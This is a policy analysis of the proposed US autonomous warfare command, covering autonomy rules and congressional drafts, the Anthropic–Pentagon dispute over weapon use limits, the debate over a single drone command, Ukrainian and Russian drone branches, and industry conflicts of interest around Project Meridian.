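ARI asks Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal attack. Commanders could waive the rule if a mission required it but would have to notify Congress, and urgent defensive systems would be exempt. ARI bases the figure partly on a laboratory study of drivers in automated cars, who understood almost nothing of a situation in less than three seconds and kept understanding more until about seven.

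A five-second delay would make little difference to most attack drones. A truck driving at 60 kilometres an hour covers about 83 metres in that time, so a camera could usually keep it in view. A subsonic anti-ship missile covers about 1.5 kilometres, roughly the effective range of a Phalanx gun, which is why defences are exempt.

The proposal is weaker as a guarantee of good decisions. ARI argues that Patriot operators with less than ten seconds could not exercise real control, yet it proposes a minimum of five seconds. It calls this a deliberately conservative floor, and it also wants better training, clearer displays and proof of a system's reliability before the Pentagon signs a contract. A law would need to specify whether the minimum applies to each target, because five seconds is much less time to approve a list of 40 than to look at one truck.

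The Senate Armed Services Committee chose another approach in its draft defense act for fiscal 2027. According to the Arms Control Association, the draft would write the standard of human judgment and the senior review into law, so a defense secretary could no longer remove them by changing a directive. Weapons would have to record how they selected targets and allow operators to intervene. The Pentagon would collect reports of failures and near misses. The draft would also ban using AI to decide to launch a nuclear weapon.

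The committee's draft sets no minimum time, so it leaves the meaning of "appropriate" open. But investigators with a record of each target selection could tell whether an operator had spent two minutes or half a second on it. The House version gives the Pentagon more discretion, and Congress had enacted neither version by early December.

### Jamming and speed

A former official from the office that rewrote the directive under Biden argued in War on the Rocks that jamming makes AI-enabled weapons necessary. CSIS says the critical weakness of today's uncrewed systems is that they depend on an operator's signal. It warns that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture" because Russia learns from every autonomous weapon it uses.

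Jamming is a strong reason to give drones navigation that works without satellites and software that keeps them on a target a person has chosen. The directive already treats a drone with only those functions as semi-autonomous and exempts it from the senior review. A pilot can also avoid jamming by controlling the drone through a fibre-optic cable. Jamming justifies letting the drone choose its own target only if nobody can identify the target before losing contact, for example when the drone must fly hundreds of miles to search for a moving missile launcher.

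Speed matters most in defence. A ship's crew cannot approve a separate shot at each of 30 missiles arriving together, and the directive's exemptions account for this. An attacker usually has more choice about when to strike. Some targets must be hit quickly, such as a launcher that will drive away within minutes, but a target will seldom escape in the few seconds a person needs to look at the picture.

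Supporters also argue that autonomous weapons could spare civilians. The US government told other countries in 2018 that automated targeting could make strikes more accurate. This is plausible when the alternative is a tired crew under fire, and a drone does not shoot out of fear or anger. Whether the software does better than a crew depends on how well it works where the military uses it.

That is harder to predict with modern AI than with older weapons. Engineers wrote explicit rules for systems such as Aegis and can usually trace why one fired. Modern recognition software learns from examples and can fail on scenes unlike them. ARI reports that Maven's image recognition had learned mainly from footage of the Middle East and Afghanistan. It worked poorly in Ukraine until the Pentagon added images from there. An enemy can also cause mistakes on purpose. In one experiment, researchers put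 pieces of tape on a stop sign, and software confidently read it as a speed limit sign.

ARI argues that autonomy is most useful in the same conditions that make a mistake hardest to stop. If jamming has cut the pilot's link, nobody can call the drone back. It then matters more that the drone was limited before launch to a small search area, a short time and a kind of target that civilians rarely resemble. A warship far out at sea fits that description much better than a pickup truck.

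### The dispute with Anthropic

In early 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, clashed over who may set such limits. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon rejected those conditions on 27 February, according to Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026). The Pentagon then took what the Arms Control Association calls "unprecedented coercive actions" against the company, and Anthropic sued the administration in March.

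Anthropic argued that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon held that it should be free to use what it buys for any lawful purpose and that a supplier should not have a veto over military operations. Human Rights Watch took the dispute as a sign that the Pentagon was unlikely to keep meaningful safeguards. The dispute doesn't prove that the Pentagon planned to put Claude in such a weapon, because a buyer may reject a restriction simply to keep its options open.

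The immediate effect on small drones is slight, because a drone that follows a truck for the last few seconds of its flight runs a small onboard program, not a large language model like Claude. Such models are more useful in the software that sorts intelligence and suggests targets. Claude was reportedly used in Maven during the Iran war. If AUTOWARCOM wants software to coordinate thousands of drones, it may depend on companies with views like Anthropic's.

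NSPM-11 requires the Pentagon to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable or restrict an AI system that troops rely on. Agencies must also, as far as the law allows, end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy. CSIS similarly argues that the government should own the software that coordinates its drones so that a chief executive's decision cannot interrupt it.

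There are good reasons not to let a supplier switch off a weapon in the middle of a war. But if suppliers cannot set limits, the limits have to come from the law and Pentagon policy. No American law bans fully autonomous weapons, so "any lawful use" includes them, provided they comply with the laws of war. The missing update to the directive therefore matters more.

### The United Nations talks

International law does not ban autonomous weapons as such either. Governments have discussed them since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a United Nations treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. A formal group of government experts took over the talks in 2017 and met again in Geneva in early March 2026. By then the talks had produced no binding rules.

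The main obstacle is that the talks work by consensus, so any government can block an agreement. According to the Congressional Research Service, about 30 countries and 165 non-governmental organisations have called for a ban, which the United States does not support. Governments that want a treaty could negotiate one elsewhere, as they did with anti-personnel landmines in the 1990s, but the United States never joined the landmine treaty.

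Washington has preferred voluntary commitments. In November 2023 the State Department issued a non-binding political declaration on the responsible military use of AI and autonomy, which 58 states had endorsed a year later. For now, the existing laws of war will matter more to AUTOWARCOM than the Geneva talks. With or without a treaty, its weapons must be able to distinguish soldiers from civilians well enough for the way it uses them.

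### Who would approve the command's weapons

AUTOWARCOM's approved mission, as Vincent quotes it, covers speed, cost and "persistent combat power" but does not mention human judgment. The omission may mean little, since mission statements are short and the directive applies to every combatant command. But the command will write tactics and train crews for the whole military, which will strongly influence how closely people supervise the weapons. The guidance to the services that was due on 4 December would be a natural place to address that supervision.

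The 2023 directive doesn't fit a command that buys its own weapons. It divides the work between developers, who design and test weapons and submit them for review, and combatant commanders, who use them as approved. The developers it names are the military departments, the defence agencies and one combatant command, Special Operations Command. If Hegseth gives AUTOWARCOM buying powers similar to Special Operations Command's, he should add its commander to that list. Otherwise the directive would not clearly make the commander responsible for testing a drone, certifying its operators or arranging its legal review.

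The command could not approve its own autonomous weapons under the 2023 rules. The two under secretaries and the vice chairman would have to agree before a weapon reached troops, and none of them would work for the commander. The commander also could not apply directly for a waiver and would have to persuade one of the reviewing officials to ask the deputy secretary.

The weak point is the earlier decision about whether a weapon needs the review. The directive requires the Pentagon to document that decision but does not reserve it for the senior officials. A working group of experts from across the department gives advice only when a developer asks. AUTOWARCOM could therefore classify a new drone as semi-autonomous, buy it and issue it without the three officials reviewing it.

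Most such decisions would be easy and correct. The difficult ones would involve drones that suggest targets to an operator. If the operator has time to look and can say no, the drone is semi-autonomous. A drone that attacks unless the operator objects within two seconds is autonomous under the directive, because it can select and engage a target without further input. A single software setting might make the difference, and the command that chose it would also be under pressure to deliver the drone quickly. Hegseth could reduce that conflict by having the working group check every drone that recognises targets, before the command buys it and again whenever an update changes how it attacks.

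## Arguments for and against a single drone command

Almost everyone in this debate wants the US military to have more drones, but they disagree about whether one headquarters should be responsible for them. Most of the published arguments date from June and July 2026 and concern RASCOM, the Senate committee's version. They apply at least as strongly to AUTOWARCOM, which Hegseth wants to give wider powers.

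### The case for one headquarters

Every service has higher priorities than cheap drones. An admiral who has to choose between overhauling a destroyer and buying 5,000 quadcopters will usually choose the destroyer, and may be right to. Supporters of a single drone command want a four-star commander with a separate budget, who would not have to make that choice.

Senate committee staff think the Replicator programme's problem was that it bought drones without forming units to use them. One of them told reporters that nobody had worked out how to "force generate and deliver those in a coherent way" to the combatant commanders, according to DefenseScoop's *Senate pushes DOD to create new combatant command for unmanned systems* (2026).

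Cyber Command's experience suggests that a four-star advocate may not be enough to get a command the people it needs. Cyber Command has always had four-star leadership, but the services still decide whom to send it. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can the Latest Plan for CYBERCOM Stave Off Calls for a New Service?*, a critic says the command has staffing problems because cyber is no service's first priority.

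Another argument for a single command is that it could set common standards. Senator Wicker wants RASCOM to "standardize the way the entire armed services use unmanned systems in combat", according to Responsible Statecraft's *Critics slam idea to create US combatant command for robots*. West can already set technical standards, so the command would mainly contribute to training and tactics. For example, if a Marine pilot takes over an Army drone mid-attack, both crews need the same handover procedure and the same words for calling off a strike.

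A separate organisation can also protect specialists from commanders who want to use them for other work. In September 2024 two well-known Russian drone operators died in an infantry assault near Pokrovsk. In videos recorded beforehand, they said that their regiment's commander had broken up their drone unit and sent them to attack on foot. An American commander is unlikely to do this, but could easily put a trained drone pilot on guard duty for six months.

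Finally, a single headquarters could spread lessons between services. Without one, if Marines in the Pacific find that a certain battery fails in humid weather, an Army unit on the next island may learn of it only by chance. The Cipher Brief's *Pentagon’s Bet on Autonomous Warfare*, an opinion article from April, predicts that a twelfth command could become the "backbone of American security for the next century" if troops and engineers learn to work together. That cooperation is the difficult part, and creating a headquarters would not guarantee it.

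### The case against

Critics reply that drones are tools, and that the military organises its commands around places and missions. *A Drone Combatant Command*, an opinion article in Autonomy Global by a former Central Command staff member, points out that there is no joint artillery or missile command. The writer fears that a drone command would set a precedent for an "AI Command" and others like it.

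Strategic Command is a partial exception, since most of its work concerns one class of weapon. But nuclear deterrence is a mission in itself, whereas an infantry squad uses its quadcopter for whatever mission it has that day.

Many drones also have to work with crewed machines. The Air & Space Forces Association argues that the people who design fighters, submarines and armoured vehicles should develop the drones that will accompany them, so that the two work together from the start. Houston Cantwell, a retired Air Force brigadier general who flew F-16s and Reaper drones, told Autonomy Global much the same about the Air Force's new jet drones. The argument is persuasive for a jet that flies beside a fighter but much weaker for one-way attack drones that a soldier launches from a truck, and Hegseth wants millions of those.

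Another headquarters would need more senior officers and staff, while Hegseth says he wants fewer. Justin Logan of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told Responsible Statecraft that a new four-star post conflicts with Hegseth's aim of cutting such posts by 20 per cent. In December 2025 the Pentagon considered reducing its combatant commands from 11 to eight. Jennifer Kavanagh of Defense Priorities, which favours a more restrained foreign policy, expects a drone command to duplicate work that others already do.

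If AUTOWARCOM's headquarters grew to the 1,400 people planned for Space Command's, at an assumed $200,000 each, its staff would cost $280 million a year, about half of 1 per cent of this year's $53.6 billion drone request. The more serious drawback is that experienced drone officers are scarce, and those assigned to the headquarters would be writing briefings instead of training crews.

Supporters want a command that will advocate for drones, but this could create rivalry with everyone else competing for the same money. Logan predicted that RASCOM would act as "a sales team for robotics", pressing for drones whether or not they were the best weapon for a job. Gary Sampson, a retired Marine officer, told the magazine that a command's functions and staff tend to survive even after its headquarters closes.

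Regional commanders already direct operations with drones. SOUTHCOM set up its own drone unit in April without waiting for a national command. James Poss, a retired Air Force major general, told Autonomy Global that the services are responsible for getting more drones and regional commanders for using them. Mark Loeben, another retired major general, said his Reaper unit often had to consult three combatant commands and the Joint Staff in the early 2010s. AUTOWARCOM would add another command to consult, unless it had the authority to settle the others' competing claims.

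David Deptula, a retired Air Force lieutenant general, warns that a separate command would create a "seam" between drone units and the commander responsible for the battle, which an enemy could exploit. The Senate bill largely addresses this concern by leaving operations to the regional commanders, but Hegseth has not committed to that.

The critics' alternatives have weaknesses too. Autonomy Global would rely on temporary task forces, cross-service teams and the existing process for joint requirements. But Hegseth had abolished most of that process seven months before the article appeared, and Replicator and its successors were also temporary bodies of this kind. A more troubling possibility is that the problem may lie in how officials use their powers rather than in the Pentagon's structure. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) reports that members of Congress worry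 that the department has not used the flexible powers they gave it in recent years. A new command would address that concern only if its commander used such powers more readily than other officials have.

### Centralising for a time

The Senate staff answer many of these objections by proposing to centralise early and hand the work back to the services later. Britain did something similar with machine guns in the First World War. In 1915 the army moved the heavy Vickers guns from infantry battalions to a new Machine Gun Corps, which trained specialist crews and worked out how to use the guns in large groups. The battalions received the lighter Lewis gun instead. The army disbanded the corps in 1922, and the Vickers later returned to the infantry. The corps had also raised Britain's first tank crews, who moved to a separate Tank Corps in 1917 and did not return.

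Drones could divide in the same way, with quadcopters ending up in every platoon and long-range attack drones staying with specialists. But it took the end of a world war and deep budget cuts to close the Machine Gun Corps. AUTOWARCOM would have a four-star commander and probably supporters in Congress to defend it against closure.

### The Army Drone Corps of 2024

Congress considered a smaller reorganisation in 2024. Pat Fallon, a Republican congressman from Texas, proposed a Drone Corps as a new branch of the Army, like infantry or armour. The corps would have taken charge of small and medium drones and defences against them. The House Armed Services Committee included the proposal in its defence bill for fiscal 2025.

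The Army opposed the proposed Drone Corps. Gabe Camarillo, then its second-ranking civilian, said the Army was still experimenting with drones in units of every size and did not yet want to confine them to one branch. The White House also argued that the corps would make soldiers too specialised, and that the Army secretary could already create a branch without a law. Negotiators left the Drone Corps provision out of the final act that December.

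The Army has since done part of what Fallon wanted without creating a new branch, by adding 15X and 390A specialists to ordinary units. This supports Camarillo's view that the Army could develop specialists without separating them from everyone else. But the Army needed two years and pressure from Hegseth to graduate one class of 390As, so Fallon's complaint about the pace was reasonable.

The Drone Corps would have dealt with careers more directly than AUTOWARCOM can. An Army branch manages its officers' training and assignments from lieutenant onwards, whereas a combatant command mostly borrows officers from the services. But the corps would have done nothing to connect the Army's drones with the Navy's.

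### The Digital Command of 2025

In September 2025 the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank founded by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, proposed a much larger change. Its report, *Offset X Evolved*, calls for a Digital Command that would absorb Cyber Command and add electronic warfare and influence operations. A new service, the Digital Warfare Corps, would staff it. A separate innovation command would develop new ways of fighting, and its budget would eventually reach 1 per cent of defence spending, or about $10 billion a year.

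In *Pentagon Needs a Digital Command*, Waterman (2025) reports that James Ryseff, one of the lead authors, compared sensors, artificial intelligence and autonomy to gears that turn one another. For example, a satellite finds a ship, software recognises it and suggests a response, and drones attack it. Improving the drones alone achieves little if the satellite's picture arrives an hour late.

Neither the Pentagon nor Congress has created the Digital Command or its corps. Cyber Command keeps its name and its old role, with a new plan for getting trained people from the services. The closest match to the innovation fund is the reserve Hegseth set up two months later to move prototypes into production, though the think tank may not have inspired it.

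The Digital Command proposal exposes a weakness in Hegseth's AUTOWARCOM, which would control drones but leave the satellites, networks and jammers they depend on to others. But AUTOWARCOM is easier to set up because its scope is narrower. The Digital Command would have merged several large organisations and required a new service, which only Congress can create.

### Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces

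Ukraine has gone further than the United States by creating a separate branch of its armed forces for drones. President Volodymyr Zelensky ordered the creation of the Unmanned Systems Forces in February 2024, and they began work that June. The branch recruits and trains its own people and also fights, so it resembles a small service more than a combatant command.

Robert Brovdi, a former grain trader who had built one of Ukraine's best-known drone units, took command of the country's drone branch in June 2025. Later that year he said the branch had about 2 per cent of Ukraine's military personnel but accounted for a third of the targets hit. He wanted to expand its share of personnel to 5 per cent, and the branch began a campaign for 15,000 recruits.

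If Brovdi's figures are accurate, each member of the branch accounted for about 24 times as many hits as the average person elsewhere in the armed forces. This comparison is unfair to the others, who include cooks, medics and infantry holding trenches. It would be fairer to compare Brovdi's crews with drone crews in ordinary brigades, but Ukraine has not published the numbers needed to do so.

Ukrainian brigades have their own drone companies and battalions, and CSIS estimates that drones of all kinds carry out roughly 80 per cent of strike missions on both sides. If the branch accounts for about a third of targets hit, drone crews outside it probably account for more than that, although missions and targets hit are different measures.

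Ukraine also filled the branch with units that were already successful. The K-2 unit developed in the 54th Mechanised Brigade and the Achilles unit in the 92nd Assault Brigade before both transferred. Their high scores therefore reflect the work of those brigades more than that of the branch. The transfers also took valuable units out of the brigades' direct control, which is what American critics fear.

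Funding makes it harder to judge how much the Unmanned Systems Forces gained from being a separate branch. In February 2025 the Ukrainian government chose five leading drone units for extra support under the Drone Line project. Four belonged to the Unmanned Systems Forces. The fifth, Phoenix, was part of the border guard and also ranked among Ukraine's most successful drone units that year. The National Guard's Lasar's Group did very well too, so a good unit with enough drones could succeed outside the branch.

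Ukraine's need for drones came before both the new drone branch and the funding. In the winter of 2023–24, Ukraine ran short of artillery shells while American aid was stuck in Congress, and brigades turned to small attack drones because they had little else to fire. Ukraine's drone production then roughly doubled each year. Because so much changed at once, nobody can say how much the new branch contributed. Its most plausible benefits are common training and the ability to move a whole drone regiment to a threatened part of the front.

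### How Ukrainian units choose their drones

Ukraine's most original reform lies largely outside the drone branch. In 2025 the government linked drone supplies to results through a points scheme and an online shop called Brave1 Market. It works as follows:

1. A crew films a strike and uploads the video.
2. Analysts check the video and award the unit points according to the target.
3. The unit spends its points on the drones, jammers or ground robots it wants.
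4. The state pays the manufacturer, which sends the equipment to the unit.

In 2025 a unit earned 40 points for destroying a tank and could exchange 43 for a Vampire, a large drone that drops bombs. By that autumn about 400 units from across the armed forces were taking part in the points system. Ukraine also gives brigades money to order drones directly, so a unit with few recent strikes still has some choice of drones.

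The points scheme gives manufacturers quick, reliable feedback, because crews stop ordering a drone that no longer works against Russian jamming. No headquarters has to predict which model will be best next month. But units on quiet parts of the front earn fewer points because they have fewer targets, and the scheme favors strikes over reconnaissance because strikes are easier to film. Officials have adjusted the scheme to reward other work, such as finding targets for artillery.

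The Pentagon could copy the shop without creating a command. DefenseScoop reports that the Senate bill would give RASCOM limited powers to buy from such marketplaces. Task Force 401 already runs one for counter-drone equipment. Copying the points would be harder because American units are usually at peace and have no strikes to film. Results from the Army's combat training centres might work instead.

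AUTOWARCOM could still be useful in such a system by checking that drones are safe, setting common standards and noticing what units have stopped buying. But if it chose the drones for the units, it would lose most of the benefit of letting them choose.

### Russia's drone branch

Russia followed Ukraine in creating a drone branch. Its defence minister, Andrei Belousov, proposed the branch in December 2024, and the deputy commander of the Unmanned Systems Troops said in November 2025 that they were operating. Ukraine's military estimated in early 2026 that the branch had about 80,000 people and that Moscow planned to double its size that year. Ordinary Russian regiments also have their own drone crews.

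The best evidence for Russian drone organisation comes from Rubicon, the unit that the DAWG's director described to the Senate as a model. Belousov created it in August 2024, more than a year before the branch was operating. By early 2025 it was attacking the roads that supplied Ukrainian troops in Russia's Kursk region, and many Ukrainians blamed it for making their position there untenable.

Rubicon had carefully chosen crews, the minister's support and plenty of fibre-optic drones. Its success shows how much a well-supplied specialist unit can do, but Russia achieved it without a separate branch. The larger organisation has to repeat that success with tens of thousands of less carefully chosen people.

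### Reactions since September 2026

Arnold Punaro, a retired Marine major general and former staff director of the Senate Armed Services Committee, compares the plan with the reforms of 1986 in *The lesson of 1986 for the Pentagon’s new autonomous warfare command* (Punaro, 2026). In his view, both address much the same question of how the department should respond when a capability becomes central to American warfare.

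Both sides can cite what Congress did in 1986. The Goldwater-Nichols Act gave regional commanders clear authority over operations, which is why Autonomy Global cites it against a drone command. But Congress also created Special Operations Command that year, because the services had neglected special operations. The disagreement is partly about whether the services are neglecting drones now. They probably were in 2023, and they are plainly paying more attention in 2026, though it is hard to tell how much of that attention would last without Hegseth.

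The former official who predicted institutional resistance told Turse that even Hegseth's repeated dismissals of senior officers would not overcome it. The dismissals could make it worse, since officers who expect another change of leadership have a reason to wait. Myers reported in late October that funding and force structure (the number and kinds of units) could hinder the command. Even if Congress provided the whole start-up budget, the services would still have to give up trained people.

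Serving officers have said less in public, where they have little freedom to oppose a plan the defense secretary has announced. Colonel Penn's complaint about slow adaptation supports Hegseth's view of the problem, and General LaNeve's renaming of an Army command shows compliance, but neither is evidence that a combatant command is the right solution.

### A test for the first two years

The command's distinctive purpose is to make the services learn from one another. If it works, a fix found in one service should reach the others much sooner by October 2029, two years after the command's planned opening, than it did before the command existed. The number of drones would not show whether the command helps, because a larger budget buys more drones under any organisation.

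The Pentagon could measure this by tracking serious faults in drones that at least two services use. For each fault, it would count the days from the first report in one service until units in another had a working fix. It would also record how long each service took to fix faults in drones that only it used.

Suppose, with invented figures, that repairs to shared faults and to the services' own faults both typically took 120 days in 2027. If both took 30 days in 2029, the most likely causes would be more money and better engineering. If shared faults took 30 days but the services' own still took 90, the command would probably deserve much of the credit. As with Project Agincourt's own measure of speed, the results would have to include unfixed faults.

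A trial at the combat training centres could also test the command's training. The Army could randomly assign some brigades crews trained to the command's standards, and give the others the same drones with crews trained in the usual way. If the first group did no better against the resident opposing force, the case for central training would be weak. Both tests need data from before the command opens, so Project Agincourt would have to start collecting it by the summer of 2027.

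## Industry influence and the "Pentagon-Silicon Complex" critique

If AUTOWARCOM becomes permanent, drone companies will gain a customer led by a four-star officer, whose job is to get more of their products to troops. Critics worry that these companies will have too much influence over what the command buys. Sharon Weinberger, a journalist who has covered the weapons industry for more than two decades, calls the wider relationship between the Pentagon and the technology industry the "Pentagon-Silicon Complex" in her 2026 book *Valley of Death*. The phrase updates "military-industrial complex", the term President Dwight Eisenhower used in a 1961 warning.

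Weinberger writes about the technology industry's growing power over the military in general. Her book came out at almost the same time as Hegseth's announcement, so it cannot be a response to the command. A week later, Turse connected this influence to the command, arguing that both AUTOWARCOM and Project Meridian, the study of future warfare that Hegseth announced in the same speech, invite conflicts of interest.

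### Weinberger's argument

The argument begins with who pays to develop a weapon. The Pentagon traditionally paid and often owned the result. Mark Urban (2026), reviewing the book for The Times, explains that newer companies use investors' money, which lets them bypass slow government buying and keep the intellectual property. They can then limit how the military uses the technology. Wright (2026), in *Beware the Rise of the ‘Pentagon-Silicon Complex’*, contrasts this with the F-22 fighter, which the Air Force flew over Afghanistan without needing Lockheed Martin's permission.

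Who owns a military supplier matters more when the supplier is hard to replace, because the military then finds it harder to ignore the owner's opinions. The Pentagon relies heavily on SpaceX's rockets, and Ukraine's army on the company's Starlink satellites. Weinberger adds that the executives who run such companies have strong political opinions, including on "whom we should be waging war against".

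Weinberger ends with investors, who valued Palantir, a data-analysis company, at about $455 billion in October 2026, although its revenue is a fraction of Lockheed Martin's. She attributes this valuation to the company's story about the future of war. In a 2024 commercial, Palantir showed a commander launching a fleet of drones at enemy ships with one click. According to Weinberger, nobody had fielded such technology and Palantir was not building it. A company whose valuation depends on such a story benefits when the military adopts its vision, whether or not the weapons work yet.

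The contrast between old and new contractors is less sharp than Wright suggests. The GAO has repeatedly found that the Pentagon lacks technical data it needs to maintain the F-35 fighter, which leaves it dependent on Lockheed Martin for many repairs. Wright's argument is weakest for small attack drones, because the Pentagon bought its first large batch from 11 companies and can drop any of them at the next competition.

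The critique of industry influence is stronger for the software that connects drones to sensors and to one another than for the aircraft themselves, because changing that software means retraining crews and reconnecting every machine. AUTOWARCOM could therefore buy aircraft from 20 companies and still depend on one of them for its software.

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over autonomous weapons shows that the government has power too. The Trump administration designated the company a "supply chain risk", and a federal court upheld the designation in the autumn, Wright reports, although the litigation continues. The Pentagon could do without Anthropic's models because other companies sell similar ones. Punishing SpaceX would be much harder, since no other company launches nearly as many rockets.

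### Repeat orders and the decision to fight

Makers of expendable drones also have a financial reason to promote tactics that use up drones quickly, because the Pentagon has to buy replacements. If pilots used up 200,000 small drones a year in training, the Pentagon would spend about $600 million annually on replacements in peacetime, and much more during a war.

But expensive weapons also produce steady income. The GAO reported in 2024 that operating and maintaining the F-35 would cost about $1.6 trillion over the programme's life, roughly three-quarters of its total cost. Much of that money goes to Lockheed Martin and its main suppliers, whereas a drone buyer can choose a different company for each order. Missiles, like drones, are expendable, and in January 2026 Lockheed Martin agreed to more than triple production of its main Patriot interceptor.

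Hegseth wants both cheap drones and expensive missiles, so the newer companies that make drones and the older ones that make missiles both stand to gain, and taxpayers pay the extra cost. If drones replaced missiles, money would instead move from the older companies to the newer ones.

Critics of drones also argue that they make war easier to start, because a president who risks no pilots faces less opposition at home. The evidence is mixed. In wargames run by the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg, national security professionals were more willing to send drones than crewed aircraft into a dangerous area, but they also retaliated less when an opponent shot a drone down. In June 2019, after Iran destroyed an American surveillance drone, Trump called off a retaliatory strike because he thought killing an estimated 150 people would be disproportionate to the loss of an uncrewed aircraft.

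One-way attack drones may change this calculation less than surveillance drones did. The United States could already attack without risking pilots by firing Tomahawk missiles. Cheap drones let it keep attacking after the missiles run low, so they may do more to prolong a war than to start one. The United States had few LUCAS drones when it attacked Iran in February 2026, so they are unlikely to have been a reason for that decision.

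### Project Meridian

Hegseth gave Project Meridian 120 days to work out which weapons and technologies the military will need and how to start developing them. According to Turse, his memo on the study is four paragraphs long. The study's subject ranges from "subterranean depths to the cislunar frontier" (the space between the Earth and the Moon), a phrase Stanciuc (2026) quotes in *Project Meridian*.

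The study's three co-directors are Elon Musk of SpaceX, Newt Gingrich, and Palmer Luckey, who founded the weapons company Anduril. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, oversees them. *Musk returns to Trump world for Pentagon war study* (Demarest, 2026) treated Musk's appointment as his return to advising the administration. A research centre run by MITRE, a non-profit that works for the government, manages the study and will write the final report, according to The Dispute Index's *Project Meridian lawsuit* (2026).

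Turse writes that the project puts contractors and technology executives "in charge of planning the military's future". That overstates their formal role, because MITRE writes the report and Hegseth can reject it. But co-directors can strongly influence a study by choosing its questions and the options it compares.

The study has no authority over AUTOWARCOM, but Hegseth's memo lists autonomy and robotics among the study's subjects. The study had not reported its findings by early December. They are due on 28 January 2027, three weeks after the Pentagon plans to propose the command's first commander and shortly before the administration would normally send Congress its budget for the command's first full year.

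Musk's and Luckey's companies already have large defence contracts. Reason's *The Pentagon is eating Silicon Valley* (2026) notes the Pentagon's AI agreement with xAI, which is in the table below and was made before SpaceX acquired the company. Reuters reported the satellite contract in 2024.

| Company | Work | Value |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | 28 national security launches, assigned in 2025 | About $5.9 billion |
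| SpaceX | Spy satellites for the National Reconnaissance Office, 2021 | $1.8 billion |
| xAI, now part of SpaceX | AI models for the Pentagon, 2025 | Up to $200 million |
| Anduril | Counter-drone work for Special Operations Command, 2022 | Up to about $1 billion |
| Anduril | Counter-drone systems for the Marine Corps, 2025 | Up to $642 million |
| Anduril | Army agreement covering many products, 2026 | Up to $20 billion |

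"Up to" figures are ceilings, and the Pentagon may spend far less. The Army's agreement with Anduril combines purchases the Army would otherwise have made separately, so it is not $20 billion in new orders. Gingrich is a political commentator and does not run a weapons company.

Luckey's views on soldiers' headsets show how expertise and self-interest can coincide. He made virtual reality headsets before founding Anduril, and he told Weinberger that every soldier will wear augmented reality before every consumer does. He knows the technology unusually well and may be right. But Anduril took over the Army's headset programme from Microsoft in 2025, so a recommendation to buy more headsets would probably benefit his company.

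### The rules for outside advisers

The ethics rules for Musk and Luckey depend on their legal status. The Pentagon did not tell NPR whether they were special government employees or contractors, according to The Dispute Index.

| Status | Conflict-of-interest rule | Financial disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Special government employee, who normally serves no more than 130 days a year | Criminal conflict law applies, with some waivers and exemptions | Usually confidential |
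| Representative, who speaks for an industry or group | Criminal conflict law does not apply | None required |
| Contractor, or an adviser to one | Terms of the contract | Whatever the contract requires |

Criminal law bars government employees from working on a "particular matter" that would affect their own finances. The matter has to concern specific companies or a clearly defined group of them. A general recommendation to buy more autonomous aircraft might be too broad, but a recommendation to buy Anduril's jet drone over a competitor's would count. Luckey could not take part in that recommendation as a special government employee without a waiver.

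The Pentagon told NPR that MITRE was responsible for the analysis and applied safeguards against conflicts of interest. Those safeguards could include excluding directors from discussions of their own products. The department has not published Musk's or Luckey's financial disclosures or any list of subjects they must avoid. SpaceX's AI division and Anduril did not answer NPR's questions about possible conflicts.

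### The lawsuit

On 2 November the watchdog groups Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington (CREW), Public Citizen, and the Project On Government Oversight (POGO) sued the Pentagon, Hegseth and Michael over the study. In their *Complaint* (2026), they argue that the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 requires Project Meridian to have a charter, open its meetings and records, and include a fair balance of views. Project Meridian had held at least two meetings when they sued.

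The plaintiffs object to the study's wider membership as well as the co-directors. POGO's *New Lawsuit Challenges Hegseth’s Illegal ‘Future of Warfare’ Committee* (2026) says that over a dozen other members have substantial financial interests in the recommendations. The complaint adds that no members would represent the public on the risks and costs of military AI. No court has ruled on these allegations.

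The case may depend on who created the group. In 1990 the federal appeals court in Washington held that the act did not cover a panel of scientists that a contractor had assembled for the Food and Drug Administration. The Pentagon could argue that MITRE's study is similar. Scott Amey of POGO disputes this. In Federal News Network's *Pentagon sued over its Project Meridian advisory committee* (2026), he says that Hegseth's memo does not describe a "contractor-like service".

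The public record offers some support for both sides. Hegseth commissioned the study, named its leaders and set its deadline two days before MITRE announced its role. But MITRE, a contractor, is to write the report.

A court may not rule before the study ends, which favours the Pentagon. Lawfare describes three earlier suits that tried to use the same act to stop the Department of Government Efficiency, which Musk led in 2025. The department kept working while the courts considered them. A late ruling could still matter. In 2020 a federal judge found that a commission on policing had broken the act, partly because its members all came from law enforcement. He eventually let the commission publish its report with a notice about the violations.

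Hegseth could have complied without excluding industry. The Pentagon's Science, Technology and Innovation Board advises the department under the same act. A federal officer attends its meetings, approves its agendas and makes information about its work public, and its members receive ethics training. The act allows such boards to close meetings on classified subjects. Eric Schmidt chaired an earlier board of this kind from 2016 to 2020, and for much of that time he also sat on the board of Google's parent company.

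### Owen West and the rules for officials

West's years as an energy trader at Goldman Sachs and as head of the Defense Innovation Unit should help him judge whether a small company can raise enough money for a factory. Vincent mentions no conflict of interest in reports on West's appointment.

As a government official, West is subject to the criminal conflict-of-interest law, which would require him to stay out of a decision on a company in which he, his wife or a minor child held a significant stake. The rules exempt diversified mutual funds and up to $15,000 of stock in a publicly traded company, but not shares in private companies, and many drone makers are private. A $5,000 investment in a drone start-up could therefore disqualify an official from a contract decision, even though $10,000 of Lockheed Martin stock would not.

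Senior officials normally file public reports on their finances and must disclose most stock trades within 45 days. The Senate Armed Services Committee also expects Pentagon nominees to sell their shares in defence contractors. West went through that process in 2017. His present posts do not require Senate confirmation, but AUTOWARCOM's commander will need it.

The conflict law does not cover enlisted personnel such as West's partner, Senior Chief Max Strasiser, but the Pentagon's ethics regulation holds them to similar standards. Another law bars officials who make certain decisions on a contract worth more than $10 million from accepting pay from that contractor for a year afterwards. This would not affect West's planned return to the Defense Innovation Unit, because it is part of the government.

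### The case for the new companies

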